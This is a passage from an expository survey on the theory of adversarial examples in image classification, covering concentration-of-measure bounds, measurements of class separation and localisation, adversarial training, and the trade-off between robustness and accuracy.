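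Strings of n independent bits, with distance measured by the number of flipped bits, satisfy α(b) ≤ 2 exp(−b²/n). If a classifier of 10,000-bit strings has an error rate of 1%, an attacker can reach an error from more than half of all strings with at most 231 flips, and from 99% of them with at most 462, or 4.6% of the bits. With a million bits, the share of bits needed for 99% of strings falls to 0.46%. Better accuracy helps little. For 10,000-bit strings, lowering the error rate to 0.01% raises the 231 flips only to 315.

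The theorem also covers spheres, Gaussian data, uniform cubes and any input made of independent parts, though its bounds are looser than those from proofs designed for one of these spaces. It applies to training sets too, because m independently drawn examples form such an input. Mahloujifar and colleagues proved that a poisoner who knows the whole training set can make a chosen failure almost certain by replacing roughly √m examples with other, correctly labelled ones, provided that failure was not already extremely unlikely.

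### Images from a smooth generator

The values in a photograph aren't independent, but Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, assume that they are generated from values that are. In their model, a smooth generator g turns a vector z of d independent standard normal numbers into an image, as many image-generating networks do. In the simplest version, smoothness means that moving z by a distance t moves the image by at most Lt, for some constant L.

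Their definition of an adversarial example is prediction change. If no label covers more than half the images, the share of images within η of an image with a different label is at least

1 − √(π/2) · exp(−(η/L)²/2).

For η = 2L this is 83%. If the images are scaled to a typical length of √d and L is 1, a change of this size is 20% of an image's length for d = 100 and 2% for d = 10,000. The proof applies the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality to z and uses the smoothness of g to carry the result over to images.

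This theorem applies even to a classifier that makes no errors. Wherever the boundaries between labels run, most images are close to one, even if a perfect classifier or a person draws them. Fawzi and colleagues accept that if small changes cannot fool human vision, then the theorem's premise, that images come from a smooth generator with a very large d, is false for real images.

Adversarial perturbations can also transfer between classifiers. Suppose two classifiers disagree on at most a share δ of the images, and no label is too common. Then the share of images guaranteed to have a single perturbation within η that changes both classifiers' answers is only 2δ lower than the share guaranteed for one classifier.

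Fawzi and colleagues compared the limit with actual networks, using a generator with d = 100 trained on CIFAR-10. They calculated that for a quarter of the images, a change of 10% of the image's length or less is enough to change any classifier's answer. A change of 0.02% was enough for ordinary networks, and 0.2% for an adversarially trained one. These networks were between 50 and 500 times more fragile than the theorem implies, so the theorem explains little of their fragility. Part of the gap may come from a cautious estimate of the generator's smoothness.

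### Bounded densities on the cube

Shafahi and colleagues dropped the generator and worked directly with images as points in the cube [0, 1]ⁿ. Their premise is that the images of some class have a probability density of at most U, where a density of 1 would spread them evenly over the whole cube. The classifier can be any function that gives this class's label to at most half the cube. Shafahi and colleagues use the corrupted-instance definition. A random image of the class is then either misclassified already or has an adversarial example within an L2 distance of ε, with probability at least

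1 − U · exp(−πε²)/(2πε).

A version of the paper prints −2πε² in the exponent, but the inequality it starts from gives −πε².

The proof is short:

1. The region with any other label fills at least half the cube. The safe images are those more than ε away from it.
2. Applying Φ to each coordinate turns a Gaussian vector into a uniform point in the cube. The slope of Φ is never more than 1/√(2π), about 0.4, so this shrinks every distance to 0.4 of its length or less. A step of ε in the cube therefore covers at least as much as a step of √(2π)ε, about 2.5ε, in the Gaussian space.
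3. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, expanding a set that holds half the probability by 2.5ε leaves out at most 1 − Φ(√(2π)ε). This is less than exp(−πε²)/(2πε).
4. The safe images have at most that volume, and their density is at most U. Multiplying the two gives the largest possible probability of drawing a safe image.

With U = 1 and ε = 1, the bound is 99.3%. In 3,072 dimensions, this ε is a root-mean-square change of only 0.018 per value. But U = 1 is degenerate, because a class spread evenly over the whole cube overlaps completely with every other class, and the classifier must already misclassify at least half of that class's images. If two classes each fill half the cube, U is 2 and the bound is 98.6%.

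This bound can apply even to a perfect classifier. Suppose images are uniformly distributed over the cube, and an image's true label is "bright" if its average value is above 0.5 and "dark" otherwise. With 3,072 independent values, the average is almost always within 0.02 of 0.5. About 99.95% of images then lie within an L2 distance of 1 from the boundary, and a classifier that computes the average exactly is "vulnerable" on all of them. Each of these attacks changes the image's true label, however, so none would count under the error-region definition.

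The premise about U is more demanding than it looks. Suppose a class is spread evenly over all images with values between 0 and 0.9. In 3,072 dimensions its density is 0.9⁻³⁰⁷², or about 10¹⁴¹, so the bound guarantees nothing even at ε = 10, a change of 0.18 per value.

Shafahi and colleagues also proved an L2 version of the earlier point that copying pixels doesn't make a task harder. If every pixel becomes a b by b block of identical pixels, the change that suffices to fool every classifier and the L2 norm of the image both grow by a factor of b. The density limit rises just enough to offset the extra dimensions.

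| Theorem | Inputs | Classifier | Definition of success | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gilmer and colleagues | Uniform on a sphere | Errs on a share μ(E) | Error region | Average distance to an error is at most about Φ⁻¹(1 − μ(E))/√n |
| Fawzi and colleagues | From a smooth generator | Any, if no label covers over half the images | Prediction change | At least 1 − √(π/2)·exp(−(η/L)²/2) of images are within η of another label |
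| Mahloujifar and colleagues | Any concentrated distribution | Error rate above α(b₁) | Error region | A budget of b₁ + b₂ reaches an error from at least 1 − α(b₂) of inputs |
| Shafahi and colleagues | Density at most U on the cube | Any that gives the label to at most half the cube | Corrupted instance | At least 1 − U·exp(−πε²)/(2πε) of the class is already wrong or within ε of another label |

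### Other norms

The cube theorem holds for the L∞ norm with the same formula, because a perturbation with an L2 length of ε changes no single value by more than ε. But the same ε allows much larger changes under L∞. A budget of 1 is small in L2 when the attacker has to spread it over 3,072 values, whereas in L∞ it lets the attacker replace the whole image.

At a more realistic L∞ budget of 0.1, the formula gives a negative number for two classes that each fill half the cube. Keeping the exact normal probability from the third step of the proof improves this to 19.8%. Hardly any further improvement is possible, because if the label depends only on whether the first value exceeds 0.5, an attacker who can change that value by 0.1 succeeds on exactly 20% of images. In the brightness task, by contrast, changing every value by about 0.02 is enough for nearly all images. Under the L∞ norm, a classifier's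 vulnerability therefore depends heavily on the shape of the classes, not just on the geometry of the cube.

The guarantee gets stronger as the number of classes grows, because each class occupies less of the cube. When 1,000 equally sized classes fill the cube and the classifier is perfect, at least 58% of images have a differently labelled neighbour within a distance of 0.1.

For the L0 norm, Shafahi and colleagues proved a separate bound of 1 − 2U·exp(−k²/n) for an attacker who may change k values. In 3,072 dimensions with U = 2, changing 136 values is enough for 99% of the class.

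### From existence to attacks on photographs

All four theorems guarantee that an error or another label is nearby, but they give an attacker no method for finding it. Shafahi and colleagues list computational difficulty among the possible ways to escape their result. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) proves that when inputs are made of independent parts, an attacker can find small successful perturbations in time polynomial in n, unless the classifier's errors are extremely rare. Gradient attacks do succeed quickly against ordinary networks, but the evidence for this is experimental.

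Photographs are also distributed very differently from uniform samples on a cube or sphere. Images drawn uniformly from the cube look like television static. Their average brightness is almost exactly 0.5, so a tiny change could turn a dark image into a bright one. Photographs differ widely in brightness, and their neighbouring pixels tend to be alike. Two classes can be far apart if they differ in a direction along which images vary a lot.

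On MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues took the direction in which the digits vary most and marked off a half-space at one end containing 1% of them. The average digit is 6.59 away from it. An ordinary convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors only 1.3 away on average. No theorem that uses only the error rate could explain the smaller distance, because an error region of similar size can lie five times as far from the digits. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, likewise calls it unlikely that the sphere bound alone explains practical adversarial examples.

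## Whether real images satisfy the theorems

The 2018 theorems assume that images are spread out, and they may guarantee nothing for a class that occupies only a tiny part of the space of possible images. Nobody knows the true distribution of cat photographs, so researchers have had to judge from samples whether the assumption holds.

### How fast errors spread

In a concentrated space, a small set of errors lies close to nearly everything. Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, estimated how far this is true of MNIST and CIFAR-10. For a set of errors E, let E_ε be all the inputs within ε of it. They looked for

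h(α, ε) = the smallest probability of E_ε among all sets E with probability at least α.

Under the error-region definition, a classifier with error rate α must have adversarial risk of at least h(α, ε). Every such classifier is vulnerable if h is close to 1, but the geometry does not rule out a robust one if h is only slightly larger than α.

Nobody can try every possible set, so the search was limited to simple shapes. For L∞ changes, it covered the densest clusters of training images with boxes and treated everything outside the boxes as the error region. A classifier with this error region would make mistakes only on images far from the typical ones. A better search could only find a set that spreads less, so the result is an upper limit on h, apart from sampling error.

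The table compares the best regions with robust networks that Madry and colleagues and Schott and colleagues had published by then.

| Data and budget | Error region or network | Error, unaltered (%) | Error, attacked (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, L∞ 0.3 | Best region found | 1.35 | 8.28 |
| MNIST, L∞ 0.3 | Madry and colleagues | 1.20 | 10.70 |
| MNIST, L2 1.5 | Best region found | 1.08 | 2.12 |
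| MNIST, L2 1.5 | Schott and colleagues | 1.00 | 20.00 |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | Best region found | 14.22 | 29.21 |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | Madry and colleagues | 12.70 | 52.96 |

Concentration could explain most of the MNIST network's errors under L∞ attack, but not those of the other two networks. On CIFAR-10 it leaves about 24 percentage points of error unexplained. L2 changes spread errors even less: one CIFAR-10 region grew only from 5.14% to 5.83% of the images when the attacker could move images by 0.49. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021) reports that searching among half-spaces gives significantly better estimates of concentration for typical image datasets.

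These regions show what is geometrically possible, but Mahloujifar and colleagues did not build a classifier that errs only there, and they note that learning one might be infeasible.

### The distance between classes

A more direct test is to measure how far apart the classes are. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) calls a distribution r-separated if any two images from different classes are at least 2r apart. For such a distribution, there is a perfectly accurate classifier that resists every change of up to r. One such classifier gives each input the label of the class nearest to it. An image of a cat is at distance 0 from the cats and at least 2r from every other class. After a change of at most r, it is still within r of the cats and at least r from the rest, so (ties aside) its label stays the same.

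They then measured the L∞ distance from each image to the nearest training image with a different label. SVHN consists of photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet contains some of the ImageNet classes.

| Dataset | Usual budget ε | Separation needed (2ε) | Smallest distance, training images | Smallest distance, test to training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
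| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

All four datasets pass once a few duplicates with conflicting labels and some very noisy images are removed. MNIST would pass even at the larger budget of 0.3.

Yang and colleagues conclude that robustness and accuracy do not inherently conflict on such data. They acknowledge that they measured only samples, while their theorem is about whole distributions, and that images near the border between classes may exist but be too rare to appear in a test set.

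A more serious weakness is that separation rules out overlapping classes but does not show that anyone could learn a robust classifier from examples. Suppose we fill 50,000 images of CIFAR-10's size with random static and label each by tossing a coin. Two such images almost certainly differ by more than 0.9 in at least one of their 3,072 values, so this dataset would be far better separated than any in the table. A classifier could memorise it robustly, but none could predict the label of a new image better than chance. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also places the difficulty in learning robust classifiers that generalise well.

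### Localised distributions

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, worked out what a distribution must look like for a robust classifier to exist. A distribution is localised, with rate a and exception b, if some set S holds at least 1 − b of its probability and

volume of S ≤ C · e^(−an),

where C is a constant and n the input dimension. Their own word is "concentrated", which invites confusion, because concentration of measure is typical of distributions that are spread out.

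Their first theorem shows that localisation is necessary for robustness. Suppose all inputs lie in a ball of radius 1, well away from its edge, and a classifier's adversarial risk is at most b for L2 changes of size up to a. Then at least one class is localised with rate a and exception b. If the classes are equally common, all of them are localised, though with a larger exception.

To see why, suppose at least a fraction 1 − b of the images with some label are safe. These images lie inside the region that gets this label, at least a distance a from its boundary, so they remain when we strip a layer of thickness a from the region. In high dimensions, that layer holds nearly all the region's volume. Shrinking a ball's radius from 1 to 0.99 in 3,072 dimensions leaves 0.99³⁰⁷², or about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴, of its volume. By the Brunn–Minkowski inequality, no region inside the unit ball keeps a larger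 share after losing a layer of the same thickness.

The "exponentially small" condition is easier to meet than it sounds. In the earlier example, a class spread evenly over values from 0 to 0.9 covers most of the brightness range in every pixel, yet it is localised with a rate of 0.105.

Localisation also isn't sufficient, because two classes could occupy the same small set. The second theorem of Pal and colleagues therefore adds a separation condition. Each class k must have a set S_k that holds at least 1 − δ of its images, and at most a share γ of its images may lie within 2ε of the other classes' sets. Then there is a classifier with an adversarial risk of at most δ + γ at budget ε. The construction resembles that of Yang and colleagues, but it allows some images to fall outside their class's set or close to another class's set.

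In one of their examples, such a distribution escapes the inevitability bound. One class lies within 0.1 of a pole of a high-dimensional sphere, with its distance from the pole uniformly distributed, and the other class is spread evenly over the rest of the sphere. The first class has infinite density at the pole, so the bound guarantees nothing. Almost all of the second class lies near the equator, about 1.5 from the pole. A classifier with its boundary 0.5 from the pole is therefore almost perfect, and no change smaller than 0.4 moves an image of the first class across that boundary.

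It is harder to establish whether photographs meet the sufficient condition. Pal and colleagues applied their theorem to the CIFAR-10 test set, treating its images as the entire distribution. This approach has the same weakness as measuring separation in a sample. For photographs in general, they appeal to the human judgement that a small change to a picture of a dog does not turn it into a picture of a cat.

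### Human vision

If people label photographs accurately and small changes do not fool them, a robust classifier exists and the data claim is false for photographs. Human vision is also evidence against the idea that any appreciable error rate makes a classifier vulnerable. Pal and colleagues point out that people sometimes confuse a 6 with a badly written 5, yet seem very robust to small L2 changes.

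This existence proof has limits. In 2018, Elsayed and colleagues made adversarial images that fooled people who had little time to look. Nobody can compute the gradient of a person's visual system, so people have never faced the white-box attacks that broke so many defences. People also supply the true labels, so if an altered picture of a dog looked like a cat to everyone, researchers would probably say that its label had changed rather than count it as a human error.

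The argument is still convincing for very small changes. If photographs had neighbours of another class that looked identical to them, human labels would be unstable under camera noise and compression in at least some directions, and people do not report this. The argument is much weaker for changes large enough to see. It also leaves open whether a neural network could learn to classify pictures as people do from a set of labelled examples.

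### How much room a class takes up

In June 2026 Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tried to measure localisation itself. They used three collections of images:

- VegSeed has 4,500 photographs of 15 kinds of vegetable seed.
- Food-30 has 15,000 photographs of 30 dishes.
- ResynthDB has 17,411 images made by ten AI image generators, and the task is to name the generator.

For each class, they computed the principal components, which are the directions in which its images vary most, next most and so on. They then fitted a box around all the images with its sides along these directions. The localisation rate is

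λ = −ln(volume of the box) / n,

so e^(−λ) is the geometric mean of the box's side lengths.

A box needs more images than dimensions, or some of its sides have length zero. A colour image of 96 by 96 pixels has 27,648 dimensions, but a Food-30 class has only 500 images. Flipping, rotating, cropping, filtering and compressing the originals produced at least 30,000 images per class, which is enough to exceed the number of dimensions. The table gives the average λ over the classes, with the value for the whole dataset in brackets.

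| Dataset | 32 × 32 | 48 × 48 | 64 × 64 | 96 × 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 0.80 (0.43) | 1.34 (0.90) | 1.82 (1.35) | 2.91 (2.31) |
| Food-30 | 0.82 (0.65) | 1.17 (0.96) | 1.53 (1.26) | 2.27 (1.86) |
| ResynthDB | 1.28 (1.17) | 1.66 (1.53) | 2.02 (1.87) | 2.70 (2.46) |

Take Food-30 at 64 by 64 pixels, where n is 12,288 and λ is 1.53. The box has a volume of e^(−1.53 × 12,288), or about 10⁻⁸¹⁶⁵, so the density inside it must reach at least 10⁸¹⁶⁵. With γ for the mean squared change per value, the inevitability bound becomes

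1 − e^(−n(πγ − λ)) / (2π√(nγ)).

The bound is informative only if πγ exceeds about 1.53, which requires a γ of about 0.49, or a root-mean-square change of 0.70 on a scale from 0 to 1. An attacker allowed that much change can erase the picture altogether, since changing each value by at most 0.5 is enough to turn any image a uniform grey. Actual attacks in the study needed a γ of roughly 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁶ or less.

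The exact values of λ are less reliable than this conclusion. The 30,000 images are variants of 500 photographs, so they are not independent, and Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues describe the augmentation as a numerical device. The box also comes out too thin in some directions when the number of images barely exceeds the number of dimensions. For independent Gaussian data, this effect would add about 0.4 to λ at 96 by 96 and about 0.03 at 32 by 32, so it could account for part of the rise. But even a λ of 0.1 would require a root-mean-square change of 0.18, far more than the attacks needed.

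Most of the localisation is also present in the datasets as a whole. On Food-30 at 64 by 64 pixels, the whole collection has a λ of 1.26, compared with 1.53 for the average class. Neighbouring pixels in any photograph tend to be alike, which confines all photographs to a small part of the cube. This confinement is enough to make the bound uninformative, but it doesn't separate one dish from another. The study did not measure the separation that would guarantee a robust classifier.

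### What happens as images get larger

If the theorems don't apply to photographs, vulnerability need not grow with image size. Shafahi and colleagues tested whether it does in 2018 by replacing each pixel of an MNIST digit with a block of identical pixels. After ordinary training, networks were far easier to fool on the enlarged digits. After adversarial training, the L2 change needed to fool them doubled when the width went from 28 to 56 pixels and doubled again at 112, in line with their theorem on copied pixels. They concluded that the extra fragility came from weak training.

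Shafahi and colleagues also compared the 56-by-56-pixel digits, which have 3,136 values per image, with CIFAR-10, which has 3,072. The CIFAR-10 network was much more vulnerable, with or without adversarial training. They attribute this to CIFAR-10's more varied images, which have a lower maximum density. That is plausible, but they did not measure the density, and classifying CIFAR-10 images differs from reading digits in many other ways.

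Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues shrank large images to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels a side instead of copying pixels, so the larger versions contained real detail. They trained 192 networks, one for each combination of three datasets, four sizes, four architectures and four regimes: ordinary training, adversarial training, JPEG compression of the inputs and denoising of the inputs. They attacked each correctly classified image with PGD, taking small steps until the predicted label changed. They measured each network's robustness as the mean squared change that was enough to alter the predicted label for 90% of these images.

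The table gives this figure for the most robust network in each case. Multiplying it by n and taking the square root gives the total L2 length of the change.

| Dataset | Measure | 64 | 128 | 256 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | Mean squared change (× 10⁻⁵) | 66.7 | 10.0 | 7.36 | 4.32 |
| VegSeed | L2 length | 2.9 | 2.2 | 3.8 | 4.6 |
| Food-30 | Mean squared change (× 10⁻⁵) | 31.6 | 14.9 | 8.65 | 5.68 |
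| Food-30 | L2 length | 2.0 | 2.7 | 4.1 | 5.2 |
| ResynthDB | Mean squared change (× 10⁻⁵) | 7.11 | 3.75 | 0.65 | 0.31 |
| ResynthDB | L2 length | 0.9 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.2 |

As images grew from 64 to 400 pixels a side, the mean squared change fell about 6-fold on Food-30, 15-fold on VegSeed and 23-fold on ResynthDB. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues call this a curse of dimensionality. The total length of the change rose on all three datasets, from about 2.0 to 5.2 on Food-30, so whether larger images are easier to attack depends on the measure. Mean squared change is the better guide to visibility, because a longer perturbation can still be fainter when it is spread over 39 times as many values. The length of the image, measured the same way, also grew about 6-fold, and the length of the change grew by less.

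A classifier for 256-pixel images could avoid this fall in robustness by averaging each 4 by 4 block, as with copied pixels. It would then be at least as robust per value as a network for 64-pixel images. But averaging loses detail, and networks for smaller images were typically less accurate on unaltered images. The networks trained on large images evidently used some of the extra detail in a way that attackers could exploit.

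ResynthDB fits this account, because the traces that distinguish one image generator from another are probably faint. Its figure at 400 pixels may be too high, because it comes from a network that relies on JPEG compression, which rounds values and can give a gradient attack misleading gradients. The best adversarially trained network at that size withstood perturbations only half as large, and using its figure would make the fall 48-fold.

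### The price of a chosen label

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also asked how much more an attacker must change to get a particular wrong label. They extended the cube theorem to targeted attacks, under the assumption that every label covers at least a share V₀ of the cube, however many dimensions it has. The proof takes two steps. Enlarging the target's region by a distance of about

√(ln(1/V₀)/π)

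makes it big enough for concentration to take over, and from there the argument proceeds as for any wrong label. For 30 labels with equal shares, the extra distance is about 1.04, and for 1,000 labels it is about 1.48. It does not depend on n. At a fixed mean squared change, the total length of a perturbation grows with √n, so the relative cost of choosing the label shrinks towards zero.

The theorem requires a bounded density, which the localisation estimates make implausible for photographs. The assumption about V₀ is also doubtful, because most images in the cube look like static, and a network may give nearly all static the same label.

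In the experiments, targeted attacks did require larger changes to the image than untargeted ones, but every combination of source and target was feasible in practice. The table shows how many times larger the mean squared change had to be, again for 90% success against the most robust networks.

| Dataset | Target | 64 | 128 | 256 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | Average | 3.82 | 3.32 | 2.17 | 2.25 |
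| VegSeed | Hardest | 6.25 | 4.50 | 2.97 | 3.15 |
| Food-30 | Average | 3.56 | 3.17 | 2.92 | 2.63 |
| Food-30 | Hardest | 5.46 | 5.00 | 4.15 | 4.41 |
| ResynthDB | Average | 3.46 | 2.27 | 2.52 | 3.90 |
| ResynthDB | Hardest | 6.46 | 3.41 | 3.71 | 6.48 |

The ratio fell with size on VegSeed and Food-30 but ended no lower than it began on ResynthDB, where Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues suspect numerical error because the changes are so small. They think the overall pattern agrees with their theorem. The agreement is weaker when the results are converted to L2 length. The extra distance in the proof stays constant, but the extra length for an average target rose from about 1.7 to 3.2 on Food-30 and from 0.8 to 1.2 on ResynthDB, and fell from 2.7 to 2.3 on VegSeed.

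## Limits from data, computation and accuracy

Human vision suggests that a robust classifier for photographs exists, but a learner may fail to find it. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, distinguished two possible reasons: the learner may need too much training data, or it may have enough data but need too much computation. Robustness might also require giving up accuracy on unaltered inputs. Researchers have tested these ideas mainly through adversarial training.

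### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss small. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, replaced the loss on each image with the loss on its worst allowed alteration:

minimise over θ the average over (x, y) of max L(θ, x + δ, y), where the maximum is over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

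The inner maximisation is an attack, and the outer minimisation is training. If the average worst-case loss is almost zero, hardly any image has an adversarial example within the budget, whatever attacks people invent later. For CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255 (about 0.031), the method works as follows.

1. Take a batch of training images and move each to a random point within the budget.
2. Change every value by 2/255 in the direction that raises the loss, and cut back any change that exceeds the budget. Do this seven times.
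3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights at the altered images, and adjust the weights to lower it.
4. Move on to the next batch and attack the network with its new weights.

Step 3 treats the perturbation as fixed, although the worst perturbation changes with the weights. Danskin's theorem justifies this for smooth functions, because the gradient of a maximum equals the gradient at the point that attains it. A small step that lowers the loss at the worst perturbation therefore lowers the worst-case loss too. The theorem's conditions don't quite hold, because ReLUs make the loss non-smooth and PGD finds only an approximate maximum. Even so, the worst-case loss on the training images fell steadily.

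The method also depends on PGD not missing much worse perturbations. Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The searches ended far apart but at nearly the same loss, with no extreme outliers. An isolated, much worse point could still exist, but attacks that follow gradients seem unlikely to find it. When step 2 used the weaker, one-step fast gradient sign method with a large budget, the networks adapted to the narrow set of images it produces and had no robustness to PGD.

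Network size also mattered. Very small networks trained against PGD gave every image the same label, although they could classify accurately after ordinary training. For the wide CIFAR-10 network, switching from ordinary to adversarial training lowered accuracy on unaltered test images from 95.2% to 87.3%. Even then, a 20-step attack reduced accuracy to 45.8%.

### How many examples robustness needs

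Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) found in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* that this kind of network could fit the whole CIFAR-10 training set under attack but reached only 47% accuracy on attacked test images. On MNIST, training and test accuracy under attack were similar, with about 90% on test images. They suggested that robust learning needs more examples than ordinary learning, and proved this for a simple distribution.

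In the Gaussian model, the label y is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input is yθ plus noise. The hidden vector θ has n values and length √n, and the noise in each value has standard deviation σ. For example, suppose each value of θ is 1 or −1 and σ is half the fourth root of n. With 3,072 values, σ is 3.7. The noise is usually larger than the signal in any single value, but the signal adds up over all of them.

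A learner with a single example (x, y) can use yx as its weights w, so each weight is 1 or −1 plus noise. On a new input, the signal parts of the score add up to about n while the noise parts mostly cancel, so the classifier errs on fewer than one input in a thousand. An attacker, however, can shift the score by ε‖w‖₁. This norm sums the absolute values of the weights, so their noise doesn't cancel and helps the attacker without helping the classifier.

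Averaging m examples reduces the noise in each weight to σ/√m. The table gives the change per value that brings the average score to zero, where the classifier does no better than chance. If the classifier used the exact θ, that change would be 1.

| Training examples | 3,072 values | 150,528 values |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| 14 | 0.86 | 0.44 |
| 97 | 1.00 | 0.86 |

The noise in the weights shrinks to the size of the signal when m reaches σ². That takes 14 examples for the smaller inputs and 97 for the larger, so the number grows with √n. Schmidt and colleagues proved that a constant times ε²√n examples is enough, for budgets up to a quarter of the signal, and that no algorithm can reduce this number by more than a factor of about log n. The lower bound holds because, after m examples, a learner's best estimate of each value of θ has a typical size of about √m/σ. An attacker with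 a somewhat larger budget can subtract the whole estimate from the input, which removes the information the learner would use to classify it. According to *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022), Bhagoji and colleagues later extended the gap to other norms.

The theorem supports the learning claim for this distribution, since θ itself gives a robust classifier that a learner with little data cannot find. But √n is only 55 for a small colour image and 388 for a 224 by 224 one, so the extra data needed is moderate. For other data, robustness can require no extra examples at all. In a second model, every input value is 1 or −1 and agrees with its class pattern slightly more often than not. One example is again enough for ordinary accuracy, and a robust linear classifier again needs many more. But if the classifier first rounds each value to 1 or −1, any change smaller than 1 disappears,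 and one example is enough for robustness too. Adding a similar rounding step made MNIST networks almost as robust as the best published ones at ε = 0.1. This works because MNIST digits are nearly black and white, which colour photographs are not.

Bubeck and colleagues argued that a lack of data cannot, in general, be the main obstacle to robustness. If a finite list of classifiers contains a robust one, a learner can test every classifier on the list against worst-case perturbations of the training examples and keep the best. The number of examples it needs grows only with the logarithm of the list's length, so squaring the length doubles the data required. They extended the result to classes of images that neural-network generators can approximate. The method is impractical because the list can be exponentially long.

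Some of the extra data can be unlabelled. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (Zhai, Cai and colleagues, 2019) splits robust error into two parts, one for answers that change within the budget and one for answers that are wrong on the original input. Checking whether an answer changes doesn't require a label, so with enough unlabelled examples, robust learning in the Gaussian model needs hardly more labels than ordinary learning. However, *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) reports that more data can lower a robust model's accuracy on unaltered inputs.

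### A task that no efficient learner may solve

Bubeck and colleagues also constructed a task for which searching through the candidates may be unavoidable. It starts with Gaussian noise in n dimensions and a randomly chosen set of hidden directions. The two classes follow different, well-separated patterns along these directions, so a classifier that uses them can withstand large perturbations. But both patterns match Gaussian noise in their average, variance and many higher moments, so the classes are hard to tell from the same noise without knowing the directions. A simple linear classifier is still accurate and quick to learn when there is no attacker, but small perturbations defeat it.

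The proof of hardness covers algorithms in Kearns's statistical query model. Such an algorithm submits a function of an input and its label and receives the function's average over the whole distribution, with a small error, but never sees individual examples. Gradient descent can work this way because each step needs only an average gradient. Bubeck and colleagues proved that any robust learner of this kind needs a number of queries exponential in the input dimension, even if the errors in the answers are exponentially small. With unlimited computation, a number of examples polynomial in the dimension would be enough.

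The theorem does not rely on an unproven conjecture such as P ≠ NP, but it does not cover algorithms that use individual examples, such as nearest-neighbour classification. Bubeck and colleagues believe the task is hard for those algorithms too. They point out that the only known problems that are exponentially hard in this model but have a fast solution outside it involve solving linear equations over finite fields.

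The construction shows that computation could be the obstacle for some task, but it has no established connection to photographs. The 2018 CIFAR-10 result is some evidence that computation is not the obstacle for photographs, since gradient descent found weights that were robust on the training images. Computation might still matter if networks that are also robust on new images are much harder to find.

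### One strong feature and many weak ones

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a distribution in which accuracy and robustness conflict no matter how much data and computation a learner has. The label y is again 1 or −1. One strong feature equals y with probability 0.95 and −y otherwise. The other features are weak, and each follows a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

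When η = 0.03, a single weak feature predicts the label correctly only 51.2% of the time. The average of 10,000 such features has mean 0.03y and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.87% of the time. An attacker who can change each feature by 0.06 can move that mean to −0.03y but can hardly affect the strong feature, which has size 1.

| Classifier uses | Accuracy, unaltered (%) | Accuracy, attacked (%) |
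|---|---|---|
| Strong feature only | 95 | 95 |
| Average of the weak features | 99.87 | 0.13 |

No cleverer combination gets round this. Consider inputs whose strong feature is 1 while the weak features have the distribution of class −1. Among unaltered inputs, these are the 5% of class −1 whose strong feature is misleading, and an accurate classifier must answer −1. The attack makes 95% of class 1 look exactly like them. If the classifier answers 1 on a share s of such inputs, it keeps 0.95s of its accuracy on attacked inputs of class 1 and loses 0.05s on unaltered inputs of class −1. Each percentage point of ordinary error can therefore save at most 19 points of robust accuracy. In general, if the strong feature is right with probability q, a classifier with ordinary accuracy of at least 1 − δ has robust accuracy of at most

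δ · q / (1 − q).

An accuracy of 99% limits robust accuracy to 19%, and an accuracy of 96% limits it to 76%.

The conflict depends on the definition of an error. After the attack, the strong feature of a typical input from class 1 still favours 1 by odds of 19 to 1, but the weak features favour −1 by about 66 million to 1, so even someone who knew the distribution perfectly would answer −1. That answer counts as an error only because the corrupted-instance definition keeps the altered input's original label.

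Yang and colleagues proved that well-separated classes do not force a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. Their measurements on image datasets are weaker evidence than the theorem, because samples from the distribution of Tsipras and colleagues, where the trade-off does occur, would pass the same separation test. Among 50,000 draws with 10,000 weak features each, every pair almost certainly differs by more than 3 in at least one feature, and the test requires a difference of only 0.12, twice the perturbation budget.

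Tsipras and colleagues accept that a classifier may exist that is both accurate and robust on a given set of photographs. Networks might still get part of their accuracy from weak features that people ignore, and would lose that part when trained to be robust. In the team's experiments, adversarial training improved accuracy on unaltered images when there were few training images, especially on MNIST, and reduced it when there were many.

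Comparisons of published networks show a trade-off between robustness and accuracy in practice. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) found that among 18 ImageNet models with ordinary training, the more accurate ones tended to be easier to fool. *VanillaBench* (2026) compares robust models with ordinary ones of the same or a similar architecture and still finds a substantial loss of accuracy on unaltered images. Robust CIFAR-10 models for the 8/255 budget were 82 to 94% accurate on these images. For a much smaller L2 budget of 0.5, some robust models matched or beat the ordinary reference model. The loss of accuracy thus seems to depend on how much change a model has to resist.

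### How large a smooth model must be

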